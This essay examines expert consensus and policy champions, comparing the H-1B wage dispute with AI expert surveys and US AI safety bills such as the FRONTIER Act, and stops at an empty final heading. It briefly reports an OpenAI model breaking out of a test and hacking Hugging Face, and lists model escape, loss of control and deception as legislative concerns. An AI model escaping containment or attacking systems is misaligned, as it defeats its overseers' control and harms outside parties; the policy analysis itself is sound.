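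Suppose that 80% of experts support the sponsor's choice on each of those four questions, and that experts' answers to one question don't predict their answers to the others. Then only about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) support every part of the bill. This overstates the problem, because experts often back a bill despite disliking part of it. But a sponsor who expects near-unanimous expert support could still face many well-qualified opponents at a hearing. On this view, politicians who hesitate are reading the evidence correctly, because the policy has less expert support than its advocates claim.

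### The dispute over H-1B pay

Borjas, the best-known academic critic of the H-1B program, agrees in *The H-1B Wage Gap, Visa Fees, and Employer Demand* (2026) that countries gain more from immigration when the immigrants are highly skilled, because such people pay more tax and rely less on public assistance. But he objects that employers underpay H-1B workers, which gives them a reason to prefer those workers to Americans. He suspects that employers can underpay them because H-1B workers find it hard to leave. About 9% of them changed jobs in 2024, compared with 20–25% of similarly educated workers.

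Borjas, a Harvard economist, took H-1B workers' salaries from the petitions that employers filed for capped visas in fiscal years 2021 to 2024. He compared these with the salaries of US-born graduates of the same age, sex, education, occupation and location, using census survey data. The H-1B workers earned 16% less, which would save an employer nearly $100,000 per worker over six years.

Two replies used the same petitions and got very different results. One came from He and Ozimek (2026) of the Economic Innovation Group, and the other from Clemens (2026), in *Immigrant-Native Wage Gaps and Immigration Tariffs*. Borjas responded to both in *Revised Version of H-1B Wage Gap Paper Available* (2026).

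| Estimate | H-1B pay relative to similar Americans | Main choices |
|---|---|---|
| Borjas, February 2026 | 16% lower | Americans' pay from 2023 only; very small local areas |
| He and Ozimek | 5.1% lower | Both groups' pay from 2023; workers in the same state |
| Clemens | 1.2% lower, statistically no different from zero | Same years; wider local areas; allows for time with the employer |
| Clemens, comparing base salaries | About 6% higher | Also removes Americans' bonuses and second jobs |
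| Borjas, revised | 15.5% lower, or 12.6% after allowing for time with the employer | All four years; metropolitan areas; same industry |

Borjas accepted some of the criticism. His revised comparison replaced the small areas with metropolitan ones and dropped government and nonprofit workers, but his result hardly changed. Much of the remaining dispute is about inflation. An employer who won a visa in the March 2023 lottery stated a salary that spring, but the worker could not start before October. Ozimek and He treat that salary as 2023 pay. Borjas treats it mostly as 2024 pay, which makes it worth less after inflation. Borjas acknowledges that other ways of adjusting for inflation sometimes halve the gap, though he thinks they are wrong.

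Clemens and Borjas also disagree about experience with an employer. A new H-1B worker has none, while comparable Americans have been with their employers for more than six years on average. Borjas cites research finding that each of those years raises pay by only about 0.6%, and his own correction for this difference is about three percentage points.

The last disagreement is about what counts as pay. The petitions list only base salary, but the census figures include bonuses, stock and second jobs, which Clemens estimates at more than 7% of base salary for comparable Americans. Borjas found that leaving out people with second jobs made little difference. His summary of the revision doesn't describe a similar check for bonuses or stock, which are common in technology, so Clemens's objection is still reasonable.

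The average gap could therefore be anywhere from nothing to about 15%, and an outsider cannot easily choose between the estimates. Researchers agree more about which workers are underpaid. He and Ozimek found that H-1B workers aged 22 or 23 earn over 20% more than similar Americans, and that H-1B workers start to earn less only at about age 34. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Amy Nice of the Institute for Progress reported that firms with a large share of H-1B workers typically paid them about $9,700 a year less than similar Americans, while other firms paid theirs about $2,600 more.

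Even if H-1B workers are paid less than their US colleagues, that would not show that hiring them hurts Americans. Clemens cites a study of accounting firms in which H-1B workers started on about 10% less, but hiring them did not lower their US colleagues' pay.

### Outsourcing firms and the wage floor

Ronil Hira, a public policy professor at Howard University, objects mainly to outsourcing firms, which supply computer workers to other companies and move as much of the work as possible to India. Hira (2023) told the Senate Budget Committee that three of them, Cognizant, Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services, had taken about a tenth of all capped H-1B visas over ten years. He described cases at Disney and Southern California Edison where American staff could get severance pay only if they trained their replacements. At HCL, another outsourcing firm, US specialists in Oracle software earned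 about $140,000 in 2015, while H-1B workers hired in India for the same specialty earned about $85,000.

The HCL figures come from one specialty at one company, so they are better evidence of what the rules allow than of what is typical. But supporters of skilled immigration make much the same complaint. Writers in City Journal who want more skilled immigrants propose awarding H-1B visas to the highest-paid applicants, and cite an estimate that this would halve the number of visas going to firms that rely heavily on the program.

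The two camps also disagree about the remedy. Employers must pay H-1B workers at least a "prevailing wage", which the Labor Department sets at four levels according to the skill a job requires. In March 2026 the department proposed raising all four. In its *EPI comment on DOL proposed rule to update the prevailing wage methodology* (2026), the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on low- and middle-income workers, supports the change but asks for a higher floor. In the table, a job at the 34th percentile pays more than 34% of jobs in the same occupation and area.

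| Skill level | Current percentile | Labor Department's proposal | Economic Policy Institute's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (entry) | 17th | 34th | 50th |
| II | 34th | 52nd | 62nd |
| III | 50th | 70th | 75th |
| IV (most skilled) | 67th | 88th | 90th |

The department also asked for comments on an alternative called experience benchmarking, which would compare each foreign worker with Americans of similar education and experience. The department's example is an accountant in Dayton, Ohio, with a master's degree and ten years of experience. If such accountants earn 20% more than the median, the lowest permitted wage would be the local median of $78,710 times 1.2, or $94,452.

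The Economic Innovation Group supports benchmarking. In its comment, He and Peak (2026) argue that it would keep more foreign graduates of US universities in the country and do more to stop outsourcing firms from underpaying. They reason that a high wage floor for a whole occupation shuts out recent graduates, who earn less than the median because they are young. Today's rules also let a firm pay an experienced worker a junior wage by describing the job as junior, whereas benchmarking would base the required wage on the worker rather than the job description.

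The Economic Policy Institute wants the department to reject benchmarking, arguing that the method is untested and would let firms pay young foreigners less than the older Americans who compete for the same jobs. It also disputes the danger to students. In the first lottery that favored higher-paid jobs, 82% of the winning applications already met the proposed entry-level floor, and the share from foreign students with advanced US degrees rose from 57% to 71.5%.

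Some libertarians disagree that the H-1B wage floor is too low. The Institute for Progress criticizes a Cato Institute report by David Bier for defending the wages that H-1B employers already offer.

This dispute is good evidence for the fourth explanation. Both groups want to stop employers from undercutting Americans, and each thinks the other's formula would do this badly. The choice of formula also affects green cards, because the same wage levels apply to workers employers sponsor in two of the main categories. But Congress does not have to make that choice. The department's rule reached final White House review in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes as rule advances* (2026).

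### What Grassley and Durbin would change

The bill that Senators Grassley and Durbin reintroduced in 2025 is the main attempt in Congress to act on the critics' evidence. The text of the U.S. Senate's *H–1B and L–1 Visa Reform Act of 2025* (2025) would change the program in several ways:

- Employers would have to pay at least the local median wage for the occupation.
- They could not replace American workers with H-1B workers, or place H-1B workers at another company without a waiver.
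- In companies with 50 or more US employees, no more than half could hold H-1B visas or L-1 visas, which are for transfers within a company.
- Foreign students with advanced science or technology degrees from US universities would get first claim on H-1B visas, followed by workers in the best-paid jobs.
- A visa would last three years, with up to three more for workers whose employers had an approved green card petition for them.

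The bill's section on allocating visas changes who gets priority but keeps the existing yearly limits. Employers sought capped visas for about 336,000 people in the 2026 fiscal year, so if outsourcing firms lost their places, other employers could probably fill most of them. The higher wage floor would deter some of those employers, but the bill would mainly change which skilled workers come.

The sponsors describe their aim in the same way. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Grassley Introduce Bipartisan H-1B, L-1 Visa Reform Bill*, Grassley said Congress had created the visas to help businesses find top talent when they could not find it at home. Durbin criticized Trump's $100,000 fee for pricing out rural hospitals and universities. Hira supports an earlier version of the bill and thinks it would increase economic growth.

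Other critics do want fewer skilled immigrants. Representative Steube's bill would abolish the H-1B. Another, from Arizona Republican Eli Crane, would stop new H-1B visas for three years and then require a salary of at least $200,000 (IANS, *H-1B reform debate spans US party lines*, 2026). People often group these bills with Grassley and Durbin's as "anti-H-1B", which makes opposition to skilled immigration look broader than it is.

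The history of the Grassley-Durbin bill is also a problem for the fourth explanation, because it suggests that agreement on details isn't enough to pass a bill. Critics and many supporters of skilled immigration agree that outsourcing firms misuse the program, yet this bipartisan bill aimed at those firms has stalled for nearly two decades.

The explanation is weaker still for green cards, the part of the policy that most clearly lacks a champion. Much of the critics' case depends on employers' control over temporary workers. Hira began his testimony by distinguishing "guestworker" programs from permanent immigration, since permanent residents can quit their jobs. The concern about competition with American graduates also applies to green cards, and experts would still disagree about how to choose the immigrants. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Immigration Policy and the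 Search for Skilled Workers* (2015), panelists thought the US system compared poorly with Canada's and Australia's. One wanted employers to bid for permits, while a White House adviser stressed that immigration policy also exists to reunite families.

### What AI experts have agreed to

Only a government can admit an immigrant, so economists who favor admitting more are endorsing a change in policy. AI companies, however, can test their models without a law, so an expert can think every company should test its models and still oppose a law requiring it. Most surveys of AI experts do not distinguish support for testing from support for such a law.

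The most quoted survey is *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), by Jonas Schuett and colleagues. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can. The researchers invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. They asked how far the experts agreed with 50 statements about what AGI labs "should" do. 98% agreed with each of several practices, including tests for dangerous abilities before release and audits by outsiders.

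That is 50 of 51 respondents, all of whom the researchers had picked. Respondents did not have to weigh one practice against another or against its cost, and on average they agreed with all 50 statements. The survey is good evidence that testing and audits were uncontroversial among specialists in 2023, but the researchers did not ask whether a statute should require them.

The questions in larger surveys have been vaguer. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. About 70% thought AI safety research should get more priority. The response rate was about 15%, so people with strong views may be overrepresented. A smaller survey of 111 experts, *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned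 about catastrophic risks. But the respondents fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an agent people might fail to control.

The Pew Research Center came closer to asking about law. In 2024 it surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 US-based AI experts, whom it found through conference programs. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But when asked whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, 56% of experts and 58% of the public chose "not far enough".

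This majority for more regulation is much smaller than the one in the 2023 survey. Somebody who wants stricter privacy rules could give that answer without wanting safety tests. Since no list of all AI experts exists, Pew warned that its figures describe only the experts who responded.

The International AI Safety Report draws on more expertise than any of these surveys. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, which was led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February 2026. It reviews the evidence on AI capabilities, risks and safeguards but makes no policy recommendations. Leaving them out helps people with different politics sign the same document, and it also means that legislators cannot cite the report as an endorsement of any bill.

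### Experts on opposite sides of the same bill

AI experts disagreed in 2024 about SB 1047, a California bill. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and made them liable for some catastrophic harms. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field, supported it. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, who are about as eminent, opposed it. Li argued that it would hurt academic and open-source work by holding developers responsible for what other people did with their models. Ng thought the law should regulate harmful uses of AI, not the underlying technology. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

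He then asked Li and two other academics to lead a study of what the state should do. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), favored requiring companies to disclose more about their safety practices, protecting whistleblowers, and setting up a system for reporting serious incidents. Li had been a prominent opponent of one safety law, but the report she co-led supported several parts of another. This may be the best evidence of expert agreement on AI legislation, because Li had shown that she was willing to oppose such a law.

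Other experts still reject stronger measures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that limiting who can build powerful AI would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. They would rather strengthen defenses against misuse. By contrast, Bengio and Hinton signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, until the public supports building it and scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely. Such a statement can show that many experts hold a view, but not what share do, because nobody counts those who declined to sign.

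Safety advocates also disagree about which laws to pursue. In 2025, Leicht advised them to avoid broad state AI bills, even ones containing safety provisions they liked. He expected opponents to blame the safety movement for every unpopular clause, and he doubted that state laws would have much effect on the most important developments. Other advocates argue that almost any reasonable rule is better than none, since having to get a second opinion before releasing a powerful model is a small burden compared with a disaster. A politician who consulted both sides could get opposite advice on the same bill.

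### Advisers who are no longer neutral

Expert disagreement matters more when politicians know which side each expert is on. Leicht thinks safety advocates did well in 2023 because politicians knew they did not understand AI and wanted somebody to explain it. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met several prominent advocates, and his government later founded an AI safety institute and hosted an international summit. The advocates could offer neutral information and policy advice at the same time.

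In Leicht's account, that approach no longer worked by 2025. Politicians believed, sometimes wrongly, that they already understood AI, so they had less use for a briefing. The experts also had political records by then, including which side they had taken on SB 1047, and a suspicious legislator could dismiss their advice because of those records.

Leicht writes from experience and offers no survey of legislators, so we can only guess how common this reaction is. But the mechanism is easy to recognize in the immigration debate. Borjas worked in the White House from March to December 2025, while the administration was designing the $100,000 fee, and Clemens stresses this in his critique. Clemens and Ozimek work for a group that campaigns for more skilled immigration. A legislator who cannot check these researchers' calculations may judge the researchers instead, although their affiliations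 don't make the calculations wrong.

A reader of Leicht's essay compared the situation to the debate over banning nuclear tests. Scientists who favored a ban relied on their authority as experts, which became a weakness when equally qualified scientists questioned whether a ban would work. But the Limited Test Ban Treaty had a determined champion in President Kennedy, who made it a priority. The Senate approved it in 1963 by 80 votes to 19, even though the experts were not unanimous.

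### Which AI measures pass the consensus test

No AI measure fully meets the test of documented expert agreement, because none of these surveys asked about a particular law, but some measures come much closer than others.

| Measure | Agreement that it is good practice | Agreement that a law should require it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing safety practices and reporting serious incidents | Strong | Fairly strong, including some opponents of SB 1047, but nobody has measured it |
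| Testing for dangerous abilities before release | Very strong: 98% of 51 experts in 2023 | Uncertain; experts disagree about who should test and what happens after a failure |
| Audits by outsiders | Very strong: 98% of the same 51 | Uncertain, for similar reasons |
| More research on AI safety | Strong: about 70% of 2,778 researchers | Not applicable; the survey did not ask who should pay |
| A ban on superintelligence | Divided | Divided |

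Disclosure probably has the most support because it commits people to the least. An expert who thinks the risks are exaggerated can favor it as a way to find out whether they are. Mandatory testing sounds nearly as uncontroversial until a bill specifies who can stop a release. At that point, a legislator can't infer much from the 98% figure about whether experts would support the bill. Advocates could measure the remaining support by surveying a few thousand AI researchers on the text of an actual bill.

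## Which AI safety proposals have champions and which do not

AI experts have rarely been asked about specific legislation, but by late 2026 Congress was working on several AI safety bills. House members from both parties had introduced two and outlined a third, and leading senators were negotiating a fourth. None had become law by early December. Of the twelve measures discussed here, four now have champions. Five have sponsors but are not a clear priority for either party. Three, including visas for AI researchers, have no prominent sponsor in Congress.

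### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. It covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations in total. The Act sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and their spending on AI over the past three years, and each tier adds duties to those of the tier below, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

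| Tier | Revenue and AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit; join a public registry |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed verifier to assess the company's safeguards continuously |

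An auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, while a verifier judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The verifier's standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves room for a developer to justify more risk by pointing to a more useful model.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to escape its developer's or user's control, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or help someone make or release a weapon.

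If such a risk is present or impending, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict or suspend a model, even one the company uses only internally. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewing it would require a new finding of danger. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, compared with $1 million for breaking the bill's other rules.

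Companies would have to report much more than the government could act on. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve no harm: unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), a loss of control, and certain kinds of deception by the model. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the bill gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in the sponsors' earlier draft. In July an OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A developer would probably have to report an incident like that, but Commerce could not use its emergency power unless it foresaw far greater harm.

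The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two gaps that the summary does not make obvious. First, officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, only Congress could bring those models under the law. Second, a research company that spent billions of dollars but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier and would not need a safety framework or an audit, because the higher tiers require revenue as well as spending.

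### The other federal proposals

On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-Calif.), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Va.) outlined a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would also require safety frameworks and incident reports, and let the government stop a model in an emergency. It differs mainly in its treatment of the states. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

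The Senate talks involve more powerful people. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report based mainly on unnamed Senate aides. Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a duty of care that would require developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. Under the proposal, the government could block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decision in court. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

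| Proposal | Stage | When the government could stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026 | When it finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Blocked on the subjects the bill covers |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline published in November 2026 | When a model poses a serious and immediate danger | States could go further |
| Senate draft | No public text by mid-September 2026 | Before release, if it judges the model unsafe | Overridden, but the extent is unclear |

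A narrower bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch". According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. The department could fine a company up to $2 million a day for having no switch and up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order.

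These sponsors agree that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model, but they disagree about who in government should have that power. The FRONTIER Act gives it to the Commerce Department and bars other federal bodies from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophe. Congress could hardly pass both this act and Lieu and Moran's bill without rewriting one of them. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes a bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, that would have a third department, Energy, test the most advanced models. Companies that refused to take part would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

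AI developers might prefer a law with hearings and time limits to an unpredictable use of trade rules. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models after learning of a way around one model's safeguards. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it had to cut off everyone.

Any bill that has not become law by January 3, 2027 will expire with this Congress, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

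### The test applied to twelve measures

The table applies the three-question test for an orphan policy to each measure and lists its main sponsors and opponents. "Unmeasured" means no major survey of the relevant experts has covered the question.

| Measure | Do experts agree? | Party priority? | Stalled without a fight? | Sponsors and status | Main opposition or objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
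| Outside testing and audits | On the practice, yes; on a law, unmeasured | Partly | No | FRONTIER Act, Hawley's bill, Senate talks | Methods are immature; dispute over who tests |
| Incident reporting | Fairly well | Partly | No | FRONTIER Act, SAFE AI outline | Dispute over state laws |
| Published safety frameworks | Fairly well | Partly | No | FRONTIER Act, SAFE AI outline | Dispute over state laws |
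| Power to stop a model | Unmeasured | Partly | No | Both of those, the Lieu–Moran bill, Senate talks | White House has rejected licensing |
| Whistleblower protection | Some support | No | Yes | Grassley; Obernolte and Lieu; 2025 bills | Little open opposition |
| CAISI funding | Unmeasured | No | Partly | Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft | Opposition to the rest of the draft |
| Chip location checks | Unmeasured | Partly | No | Tom Cotton; 2025 bill | Chip makers |
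| Strict liability | Divided | No | Partly | Durbin and Hawley; 2025 bill | Developers, some academics |
| Safety research grants | On more research, yes | No | Yes | Research provisions in the June draft | Competition for money |
| Required insurance | Unmeasured | No | Yes | No prominent sponsor | Hard to price |
| US-China incident hotline | Unmeasured | No | Yes | No prominent sponsor | China may not answer |
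| Visas for AI researchers | On skilled immigration, yes | No | Yes | No prominent sponsor | Opponents of immigration |

No AI safety proposal clearly has expert support but neither opponents nor a champion. Whistleblower protection, research grants and researcher visas come closest. All three have some expert support, and all but the visas have few opponents of their own.

### Testing, reporting and the power to stop a model

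The first four measures have champions because some politicians have spent time and taken risks on them. Trahan kept working on her proposal after a safety group ran ads against her. She and Obernolte spent seven weeks revising their June draft and narrowed its preemption of state laws. The advocacy group Public Knowledge opposed the draft but endorsed the new bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, also praised the changes but asked for more.

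Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act within days of the Hugging Face break-in. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the break-in as a reason for supporting the bill (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). Her cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, then pushed for a committee vote in September and new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

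It is less certain that party leaders care enough. Thune's part in the talks is the best sign that they do, since a majority leader has little time to spare. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill by mid-September. But Cruz had canceled a committee meeting on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). AI was rarely the main issue in the midterm campaign, according to the Lawfare article *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026).

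Measures that help identifiable victims have moved faster. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let people sue anyone who makes or shares sexually explicit fakes of them, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Both this bill and Cruz's choice of child safety fit the theory that politicians get more credit for helping people whom voters can see.

Few opponents now attack incident reporting or published frameworks directly. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on both (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), so the largest developers have to do much of this work anyway. The argument is about whether a federal law should replace the state ones. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards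 set by the government, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The FRONTIER Act provides much of the first two but only part of the third.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal proposal so far for frontier AI safety, but thought that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses that objection. It would block state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risks, but leave states free to protect children, regulate how people use AI and apply their general laws to AI companies.

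A more basic objection to mandatory audits is that they may depend on methods that do not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) gave this warning about the risk evaluations and outside audits in another proposed federal framework. If it is right, a law could produce paperwork that reassures people without showing that AI systems are safe. The FRONTIER Act partly accounts for this by making each verifier submit its methods for approval and letting the government revoke the verifier's license if those methods become obsolete. But the Commerce Department would have only 180 days to write the licensing rules, and it would need staff who can recognize a good method.

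Independence is another weak point. In September the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objected that developers either test their own models or choose who does. It proposed an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would still choose and pay their auditors, though neither could have a financial interest in the other. The bill also requires a yearly report on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors in much the same way, and some of those audits have failed notoriously.

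President Trump is the most powerful skeptic of giving the government power to stop a model. His June 2026 order on AI explicitly rejected mandatory licensing and approval before release, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). He could accept the House bills without contradicting himself, because an emergency order against a particular model is not a license. The Senate draft, which would let the government block a release, comes closer to what he rejected. But ten days after the order, his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

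These four measures have already been noticed, but their supporters still need to agree on a text. From January, supporters will also need Democratic committee chairs to make time for the measures.

### What the European Union already requires

Several of these measures are already law in the European Union. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

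Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself, require a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. EU whistleblower law also protects people who report breaches of the act.

Safety frameworks and outside evaluations are less clearly required. Both appear in a code of practice that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the act. Developers that don't sign must show compliance in some other way.

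The EU also has a form of strict liability. From December 9, 2026, new product liability rules let people harmed by defective software claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless, although they must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability after member states failed to agree on it. The EU has no general requirement for AI developers to carry insurance and no rule that makes chips report their location.

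American developers must follow the AI Act for models they sell in Europe, which weakens the argument that similar US rules would be too expensive. There is still a case for a US law, because the European rules apply mainly to models that companies put on the EU market, while the FRONTIER Act would also cover dangerous models that a company keeps for itself. The July break-in partly involved an unreleased model.

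### Measures with sponsors that get left out

Whistleblower protection shows that a measure can have respected sponsors and still be dropped from a bill. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to stop AI companies from retaliating against employees who report dangers or lawbreaking, and Obernolte and Lieu introduced a House version. Obernolte and Trahan included whistleblower protections in their June 2026 draft, but the FRONTIER Act has none, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out. An employee could report an incident to the government through a channel the bill creates, but the bill would not stop the company from firing them for it.

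The omission may have an innocent explanation, since the sponsors built the FRONTIER Act from only part of the earlier draft, and a bill about employment law usually has to go through another committee. But somebody would have had to insist on the protections, and apparently nobody did. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September treated them as something for Congress to consider later, not as a minimum. A measure with little open opposition is often easy to drop because dropping it upsets few people.

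The June draft would also have given CAISI, the testing body, $300 million, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*, but none of the FRONTIER Act's nine sections funds it. Even if a law authorized the money, Congress would normally have to provide it in a separate spending bill. Several of the proposals depend on government experts who can judge a company's tests, and Klobuchar has said that any Senate deal must make developers work with such experts. A sponsor who wants that has to win support for both the rules and the budget.

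Chip location checks have more political support than most of the other measures in their group because many members of both parties want to be tough on China. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a bill in May 2025 that would require export-controlled advanced chips to have a way to verify their location, and chip rules have come up in talks on the annual defense bill. Cotton's bill is meant to catch smuggling to China, but the same technology could help a government find large clusters of chips being used to train a dangerous model. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, is a determined opponent. It argued in 2025 that building kill switches and back doors into hardware would create weaknesses that hackers could exploit. A location check need not include either, though a chip maker could reasonably fear that one control would lead to another. Advocates also lack good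 public estimates of what the more ambitious versions would cost.

Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care. The Senate draft's duty of care is weaker, since a developer could defend itself by showing that it had tried hard enough to prevent a disaster. Supporters of strict liability argue that developers know their models best and will make them safer if they have to pay for the damage. Opponents reply that a developer cannot control what millions of users do, which was also Fei-Fei Li's objection to California's SB 1047. Liability is also least effective at deterring the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns.

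In September 2025 Durbin and Hawley introduced a bill that would let people sue AI developers under product liability law. Durbin retires in January 2027, so the bill will lose one of its two main sponsors. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) raises a narrower liability problem, arguing that legal protections written for traditional weapons makers can shield AI companies when models they sell to the military fail. The FRONTIER Act would fine developers, but the fines would not compensate anyone the developers had harmed.

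Research grants ought to be the easiest measure on the list, because most of the AI researchers surveyed want safety research to get more priority and grants don't force companies to do anything. The National Science Foundation ran a $20 million program for AI safety research in 2023, and the June 2026 draft included provisions on AI research and safety, according to the Cato Institute. Few voters would ever hear about a grant, so politicians would get little credit for one. This lack of credit explains their neglect of AI safety better than fear of powerful opponents alone, which wouldn't have stopped them from spending heavily on research by now.

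### Ideas that had no draft in 2025

In 2025, some proposals had not yet reached legislators. Eleven ideas that appealed to AI safety advocates had little or no usable text, or left basic questions unanswered. About half have made some progress since.

| Idea | What was missing in 2025 | Change by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Model laws for every state | Federal bill introduced |
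| Monitoring computing power | Costs, inspectors and penalties | Cotton's bill covers chip location only |
| Enforceable industry standards | A way to hold companies to voluntary federal guidance | FRONTIER Act would set binding minimums |
| Access for outside researchers | Rules on who gets it and on what terms | FRONTIER Act would give it to licensed verifiers only |
| Safety research grants | A budget and program | Research provisions in the June draft |
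| Required insurance | Minimum coverage and exclusions | Little visible change |
| US-China hotline | Staff, authority and procedures | Little visible change |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Treaty text or a US ban | Little visible change |
| Sharing windfall AI profits | Language for a company's charter | Little visible change |
| Antitrust waiver for safety talks | A letter for the Justice Department to sign | Little visible change |
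| Visas for AI researchers | Who would qualify, and under what authority | Conditions have worsened |

Most of the proposals that advanced could fit into a bill about frontier developers, while most of the others need action from someone outside Congress. For example, one needs a company's board to promise to give away its windfall profits, and another needs the Justice Department to tell rival developers that it would not prosecute them for agreeing on safety standards. A sponsor in Congress would not do much for either proposal.

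Setting up the hotline is mainly a job for the president. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs in 1963 through an agreement between governments, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages traveled. An AI hotline would let officials warn each other about a runaway model or explain that a cyberattack was an accident. They would need to decide in advance which incidents justify a call, who may answer, and how to make sure the caller is not a deepfake.

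A new hotline between the United States and China would help only if both governments were willing to use it during a crisis, and their willingness is probably a bigger problem than the technology. American and Chinese defense officials have had a direct phone link since 2008, but China's defense minister declined to take a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. No organized group has much reason to oppose a hotline, but a president who set one up would get little credit for an emergency that ended quietly.

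Mandatory insurance for AI developers is at an earlier stage. Insurers would charge careless developers more and refuse to cover the most reckless ones, giving companies a financial reason to be safe before anything went wrong. Car and nuclear power insurance are precedents, but insurers set prices from past losses, and there are no past losses from AI catastrophes. A bill would also have to specify how much coverage a developer needs, which harms it includes and who pays if a disaster bankrupts the insurer. Until somebody answers these questions, there is no specific proposal for politicians to sponsor or AI companies to oppose.

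### Visas for AI researchers

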